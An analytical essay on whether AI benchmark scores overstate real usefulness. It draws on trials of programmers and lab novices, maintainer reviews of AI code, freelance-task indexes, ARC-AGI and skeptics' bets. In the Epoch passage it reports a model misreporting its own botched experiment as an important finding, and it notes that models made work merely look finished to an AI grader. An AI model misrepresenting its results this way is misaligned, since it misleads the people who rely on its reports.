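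Driverless cars are evidence against the idea that people always underestimate AI, and the Olympiad suggests that benchmarks weren't the only thing that surprised them. But cases chosen after the event can support almost any conclusion. People still talk about the economist Bryan Caplan's bet on AI's exam grades because he lost it. Christiano and Yudkowsky arrived at their bet by looking for something they disagreed about, and Christiano wished they had found more bets.

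Lists of questions written in advance avoid most of this problem. The Olympiad question and the tournament's questions on climate technology came from such a list. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because most of the unlikely events they considered didn't happen.

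The Planned Obsolescence author's ten predictions for 2026 also form a complete list, but the list is short and the author scored it with help from AI models. The author gave five predictions an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so about five should come true overall. By mid-August, two clearly had. An AI had finished a Pokémon game, and other AIs had solved the hardest Olympiad problem. Up to two more predictions had arguably come true. At a steady pace, about three would have come true by then, so the count alone doesn't show that AI was ahead of the forecast. The author also considered how close AI was to completing the remaining tasks, and thought progress was 30% to 50% faster than expected.

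Progress was uneven across the list. AI was far ahead of the predictions in mathematics, but roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. No AI was known to have planned a wedding from start to finish, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. The author chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and warns that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A list of events can therefore favour AI as a benchmark can, even when there are no questions to leak.

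## Test scores compared with results at work

A company's revenue shows that customers will pay for its AI, but not how much work they get done with it. If AI systems scored well mainly because the tests were weak, people who use them at work should be disappointed. Researchers have found several cases of such disappointment, but these can have different causes.

A system's score may be inflated, or the test may leave out parts of the job. The system may also do its share well while people or organisations delay the rest, as when a programmer writes code twice as fast but a colleague takes as long as ever to review it. Inflated scores and incomplete tests both support the explanation that benchmarks were easier than they looked, but a slow reviewer doesn't, because the system has the ability its score suggests.

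### Experienced programmers

The best evidence comes from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets AI help or which tasks they get it for. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran one between February and June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers knew these projects well, having contributed to them for five years on average.

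They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took about two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and when they could, they were still free not to. The tools they used most were Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers forecast how much time AI would save, as did 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI.

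| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

AI slowed the programmers down, and they didn't notice. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging tasks in general. METR (2026) gives a wide confidence interval for the slowdown, from 2% to 39%.

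Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

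The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing reported bugs. That score could be accurate and the slowdown could still occur. An expert who can fix nearly every bug gains little from a system that fixes half of them, especially if the expert has to check whether each fix works. The test does leave out the need for unwritten knowledge. But the programmers' familiarity with their projects isn't a flaw in the test, and Becker and colleagues think AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

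Earlier experiments had found large time savings on simpler tasks. In one by Peng and colleagues, AI cut the time programmers needed to build a basic web server by 56%. Becker and colleagues point out that this task probably resembles a lot of material in the models' training data, so the result may have overstated the AI's ability, as a leaked test question would.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

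METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

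Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The saving across all ten is 18.5%, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure 5%.

Other problems could distort the results in either direction. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

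An outside analyst estimated a time saving of 20% in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). The analyst chose high values to see how much the missing tasks might matter, so this isn't a best guess. METR thinks AI probably saved programmers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Asking programmers directly wouldn't settle it, since those in the first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR (2026) also warned, when it introduced a survey on the same subject in May, that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

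### Novices in a biology laboratory

A larger trial tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

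The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In a separate study, subject-matter experts had expected 27% and superforecasters 12%.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its results are consistent with a wide range of effects. The forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out even an effect that large. They also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which the results make very unlikely. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

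Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On one basic task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined data from all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

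Models of that period did much better on written tests. Hong and colleagues note that the leading ones had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy on written and computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper's claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate uses a ratio of odds. On one test with long answers, models made no clear difference.

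The tests therefore seem to have left out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. They can't measure manual skill, and experts wrote many of the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also made mistakes on one of the tasks. More practice with models might have helped, though participants who used them more did no better on the basic task.

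In both trials, forecasters overestimated how useful AI would be at work, whereas Hypermind's contestants had underestimated its test scores. This pattern would appear if scores overstated usefulness, but it could also reflect forecasters' general tendency to overestimate effects in social science studies, which Hong and colleagues note, citing DellaVigna and Vivalt. The forecasters in the biology trial also overestimated how many people would succeed without models, so they misjudged the difficulty of the work as well as the value of AI.

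### Would a project accept the code?

An open-source project's maintainers, the programmers who look after it, decide which changes to accept. To pass SWE-bench Verified, a change only has to satisfy automatic tests. In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers were not told which changes came from AI.

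The maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes too, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points lower on average than scores from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass these tests.

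If maintainers rejected a change because it didn't fix the bug, it had passed the automatic test in error and the score was inflated. If the change fixed the bug but was rejected because it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, the score was accurate but the test left out part of the job. Maintainers found both kinds of fault, as well as fixes that broke other code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more of the tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes also had faults in their core function. Code quality was the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

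The comparison puts AI at a disadvantage because the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments from a reviewer and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The comparison also favors AI in one way, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a programmer add tests for new code.

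As with leaked questions, unacceptable changes can explain fast progress only if they inflated later scores more than earlier ones. METR found some sign of this, since scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than those based on tests. But the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

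### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much paid work AI agents can do from start to finish. The index has 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

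When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder had reported 16.1% for Fable 5 from an earlier count. With 240 projects, the top score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

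Leaked answers can't explain much of this rise, because 230 of the projects are private. But some of the rise comes from a better setup. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, while the newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Each newer agent also had a second agent criticising its work and could use professional design and editing programs on a full desktop computer. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had largely the same setup apart from the budget, so the doubling between them is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

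In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed crudely made prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was rough and misshapen.

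The second example shows that an automatic grader can inflate scores even on real projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators' overall rate for four earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, between two and three times the human figures. Newer models had apparently become better at making work look finished. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a grader can be useful for comparing models even if it badly overstates how much they can do.

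The results also limit what we can infer from METR's time horizons about work in general. Models do worse on software tasks that take people longer, but they did about as well on the long freelance projects as on the short ones. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, yet finished in minutes some work that takes people hours. A horizon of 12 hours on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

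The agents that scored 2.5% on these projects in late 2025 used models that did well on many popular benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly tested other skills, so the gap is better evidence that the tests were narrow than that the scores were false. The index is also narrower than a freelancer's job, since it excludes work that involves talking to clients. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they think its projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could replace a whole profession.

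### More code, but fewer extra releases

Observational studies can follow far more people than a trial, but the people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. It compared each programmer who had started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

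The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects that programmers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions of a program) by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is the better figure to compare with the 30%.

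Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck. They model each stage of software production as a combination of the output of the previous stage, X, and human effort, H. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, the standard equation for this is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the output of the stage and ρ describes how easily X can replace H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to ρ = −3. If X and H both start at 1 and AI doubles X, then Y rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise Y by only 26%, because someone still has to review it. Over several stages, a huge increase in code can shrink to a small increase in releases.

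If this is right, the small rise in releases is weak evidence against the tests, because a model could deserve its full score for writing code and still leave the reviewing to people. But the data also fit another explanation. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can increase the amount of code or the number of changes without getting more work done, for example by writing the same program at greater length. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the tools together multiplied the lines of code by about 17, but useful work almost certainly rose by less than that. The loss between writing and releasing code may therefore be smaller than it appears, because some of the extra code didn't represent extra work.

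Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data can't show which. The study doesn't measure code quality directly and leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

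### Newer models on real tasks

Several of these results are for models that were old by late 2026. The programmers in METR's first trial mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Participants in the biology trial had OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The newest model in the maintainers' review was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5's freelance score is more recent, but it predates GPT-6 Astra.

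In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how newer models did on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. They judged the models' work by the standards they would apply to a colleague's. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In an earlier attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task.

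A score of 65% still meant that someone would have to reject or revise the work. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding, which are also the easiest to turn into a benchmark.

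Hong, Burnham and Bye had removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The 65% therefore leaves out a task that AI could already usually do. A model could also improve from 65% to 90% on every remaining task without producing anything people could use unchecked. That large gain in ability might have little effect on their work until the model met the last few requirements.

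## Skeptics' claims about inflated scores and how they fared

Skeptics had argued for years that test scores overstated AI's abilities, so the disappointing results at work would not have surprised them. But they made different claims. If a model scored 90% on a law exam, one skeptic might say the score was inflated because the model had seen the questions. Another might say the method used to build the model can never produce legal reasoning, however large the model gets. A third might accept the score and the skill but deny that this amounts to general intelligence.

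Results on new exam questions can refute the claim about inflation, and a better model built the same way can refute the claim about the method. The claim about general intelligence is hardest to refute because people don't agree on what would count as having it.

### Chollet on buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or providing unlimited training data. Suppose two students both score 80% on an exam, one after ten practice papers and the other after a thousand. They have the same skill, but the first learned it from far less practice. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew and how much experience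 it had.

This argument is closer to the complaint about narrow skills than to the one about false scores. But Chollet also doubted deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, cite his view that it produces systems that can't handle situations slightly different from their training data. They add that he told an interviewer there was no fix for this.

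### The first two versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to match his definition. It is now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In a simple task of this kind, the first grid in each example might show green outlines on a black background. The second grid would be the same, except that yellow fills every closed outline. The new grid might have three outlines, one of them with a gap, and the solver would have to fill only the other two. The solver has no answer options to choose from and needs no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as shape and enclosure.

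ARC-AGI-1 lasted much longer than most benchmarks. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries in a public contest in 2020 mostly searched combinations of simple operations for a program that fitted the examples, and scores then rose only gradually for several years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2024 scored 55.5%. By 2026, models had nearly saturated the test, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98%.

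The second version, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the format, and its main leaderboard uses 120 non-public tasks. Solvers get two attempts at each task because some are ambiguous, and at least two people solved each one under the same rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best competition score of 2025 as 24%. The fall from 55.5% on the first version doesn't measure score inflation, because the new tasks were deliberately made harder, particularly for systems that had beaten the first version by using more computing power.

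Spending mattered on these tests, as expected from Chollet's argument. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

The third version of ARC-AGI was the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests. The solver plays a small turn-based game without instructions instead of studying finished examples. It has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, no frontier model reached 1%, although people could solve every game.

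Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

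| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The 99.9% isn't obviously inflated, since people also remember their earlier reasoning while they play. But it can't be compared with other models' scores from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

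ARC Prize also counted moves, which is the closest the test comes to measuring learning efficiency in Chollet's sense. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many.

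This comparison has some weaknesses. The players earned $5 for each game they finished, with no mention of a bonus for using fewer moves, so they may not have tried to limit their moves. Move counts also measure only experience with the game itself, not what Astra learned in training. But the baseline excludes people who failed a level, which probably makes it harder to beat.

The result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction, made before the launch, that models would need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize now calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do and accepts that it has met the test's standard. But it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

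Chollet's doubts about the method have therefore held up badly, at least for small games. Astra coped with environments it had apparently never seen, and in the Standard harness it had only its own notes to rely on. If Astra's developers trained it in ways that didn't exist in 2019, Chollet could still have been right about the systems of that time, but not that the problem had no fix.

His argument about buying skill remains sound, and it applies to his own tests too, because developers can train models on invented grid puzzles or games without seeing any private tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar worry, that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* asks whether a model that solves a task on version 1 has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related grids. A high score alone doesn't show that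 a model has general intelligence or has learned a reusable rule.

### Marcus and Davis's lists of failures

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who were both involved in the Winograd Schema Challenge, tried to show what models lacked by publishing the models' mistakes. In January 2020 Marcus listed errors by OpenAI's GPT-2. When he gave it a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2's continuation gave the total as five.

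GPT-3 came out a few months later, and the pair criticised it that August in the article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" as the continuation of one of their stories, in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it.

OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157, of which they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, first trying them on a game that used a version of GPT-3 and dropping those it answered sensibly. As Bowman warned about tests built from one model's mistakes, such a list can reveal weaknesses but not how common they are.

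Others soon tried the same prompts on newer models. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 did well on the prompts GPT-2 had failed. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who bet on image generators, published a longer retest in *My Bet*. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* repeated his questions.

| Model retested | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
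| Updated GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 |
| Updated GPT-3 | 6 that the first GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | All 15 of these | 15 |

Alexander gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The updated model's answer had him wear the bathing suit but described this as inappropriate.

Davis objected that Alexander had tested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. The method also finds some improvement when there is none, because GPT-3 could answer the same prompt differently each time. If it had a 45% chance of success on every prompt, the success rate in the 2020 tests, retesting six failures would produce 2.7 successes on average. Alexander's 4.5 is higher, but the sample is tiny.

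In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) went back to their full set of about 80 prompts and found much less improvement than Alexander's six examples had suggested. Marcus writes in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the updated model gave fewer absurd answers and got some old prompts right, but got worse on others.

New failures were still easy to find. Davis told GPT-3 to think step by step and asked it when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and answered nine months. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis describes another set of failures as "somewhat cherry-picked".

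### What the failures were meant to show

Alexander argued that bigger models tend to correct each published failure within a year or two. Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer had risen, but he thought the models still lacked real understanding of the physical and social world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find plenty.

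They disagreed about what such failures meant. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, complained that Alexander had misrepresented him as saying that the failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, saw the prompts as evidence about whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, not as benchmarks or bets. They would still have served that purpose if a machine matched people by working differently, as aeroplanes fly differently from birds.

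The lists were sound evidence about GPT-2 and GPT-3, but within three years they had failed as a guide to which questions would stay hard. They don't bear directly on whether benchmark scores were inflated, since a model's MMLU score could be accurate even if the model wrote nonsense about grape juice.

Marcus's claim about the method is still in dispute. He wrote that large language models are inherently weak at understanding the world unless developers combine them with symbolic systems, which are programs that follow explicit rules. Many of today's agents write and run programs as they work. A skeptic could credit the agents' success to those programs, while a supporter of language models could reply that the model wrote them.

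One commenter on the GPT-4 retest argued that critics can reasonably keep naming new tasks, because nobody has an exact definition of flexible human intelligence. Another replied that if some kinds of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark from them that new models keep doing badly on. Naming new tasks is fair if the argument is about general intelligence, but a claim that the method behind these models can't do a particular task has to be tested on that same task.

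### Did OpenAI patch the published failures?

Fixed examples prove little if developers trained a model on them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) details a stronger accusation, which the economist Gary Smith made that year. In January, Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. One answer was that it was safe because the stairs curved outwards. In March, he asked twice more, and GPT-3 advised against it both times.

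Smith then found that some evasive answers became direct overnight. When asked on 18 March whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football, GPT-3 responded that there was no easy answer. The next day, it answered no. OpenAI had disclosed hiring about 40 contractors for its training data, and Smith concluded that they were correcting answers by hand.

OpenAI denied employing people to edit the model's answers, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The contractors had helped create fine-tuning data, which can improve answers to many questions at once. Chance may explain the overnight changes in the answers. When a reader asked one of Smith's questions several times, about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, the model gave both good and bad answers.

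The weaker charge is that published failures ended up in the training data. Marcus raised this possibility and noted that outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI kept the data secret. The available evidence suggests this isn't the main explanation. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of the original prompts and found no sign that the originals got special treatment. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 and got equally good answers. Another commenter pointed out that web pages about the failures mostly repeat the wrong answers, so a model that copied them would do worse. These checks were informal, and the question still hasn't been properly tested.

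### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI wouldn't earn top grades on his exams. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm, and Caplan argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of heavily promoted technologies disappoint. Matthew Barnett, who had called the MATH benchmark easier than it looked, took the other side. Barnett wins $500 if an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each.

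Within three months, Caplan had nearly lost the bet. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, enough for an A and for fourth place among his students. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year and a B in three years. He didn't concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the earlier D grade was in GPT-4's training data, although friends assured him that the model had no new data. To check, he gave it an exam he had just set. It scored 74 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023). This small retest with new questions, run by a skeptic with a stake in the outcome, showed no sign of inflation.

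Caplan knew he was marking an AI, so his judgment could have affected the grades, but he had bet on a low grade. Barnett, who had bet on a high one, also gave the first exam an A in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, after trying to copy Caplan's strict marking.

GPT-4's marks on individual questions partly support the complaint about narrow skills. It got full marks on the two questions about what particular writers had argued, which it could have answered from memory. It got only 3 out of 10 on a question about whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, which requires basic supply-and-demand reasoning. Without the two questions about writers, it scored 53 out of 80, or 66%. That is still above the 60% Caplan required for an A, so recall alone doesn't explain the grade.

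Caplan's forecast was clearly wrong about how fast AI's grades would improve. He hadn't claimed the scores were false, and the bet doesn't test whether an AI that passes economics exams could do an economist's job.

### Professional exams and planning

GPT-4's best-known exam result was its claimed place in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated version of the bar exam that American lawyers must pass. Rogers and Luccioni report that Martínez soon questioned this claim, citing improper evaluation and possible contamination. A percentile can mislead even if the score is right, because the same score might be in the top 10% of one group and near the middle of a stronger one.

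The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also worried about contamination, but their broader objection was that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so even an accurate score would be a poor guide to how useful a model is to them. The trials and freelance projects described earlier support this view for programming, laboratory work and design, although none of them tested lawyers. Caplan's new exam is evidence against contamination as a general explanation for GPT-4's exam results, but it doesn't rule out contamination on the bar exam.

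The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models retrieve something close to plans in their training data rather than planning. Renaming the objects and actions in a planning puzzle would test this by removing the familiar wording, much as altered questions exposed shortcuts in older models.

ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, but it also removes familiar wording, since its games come without instructions. Astra's notes for one game listed which mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten, and in what order, which looks like planning. This is good evidence against applying Kambhampati's claim to the newest systems. It doesn't show that he was wrong about earlier models that answered without long reasoning or trial and error.

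### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
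- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert's guidance.
- Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
- Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
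- Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
- Translate mathematical proofs from published papers into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage would therefore need a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

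The bet was still open in late 2026, with more than a year to run. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, but the benchmark's games are far simpler than most commercial ones. AI agents have also produced computer-checked proofs of open questions, but the last task is to translate other people's proofs faithfully, and the terms require success on all 20 papers in a set from different fields.

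The bet's terms allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems. A panel of judges will decide, and it can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided that doing so would take modest resources. The bettors suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. This rule removes a common excuse for a missed forecast, that nobody tried the task, but leaves a lot to the judges' opinion.

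Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because three of the tasks call for prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries, which hardly any person could produce. If AI did the other seven tasks but none of these three, Marcus would win.
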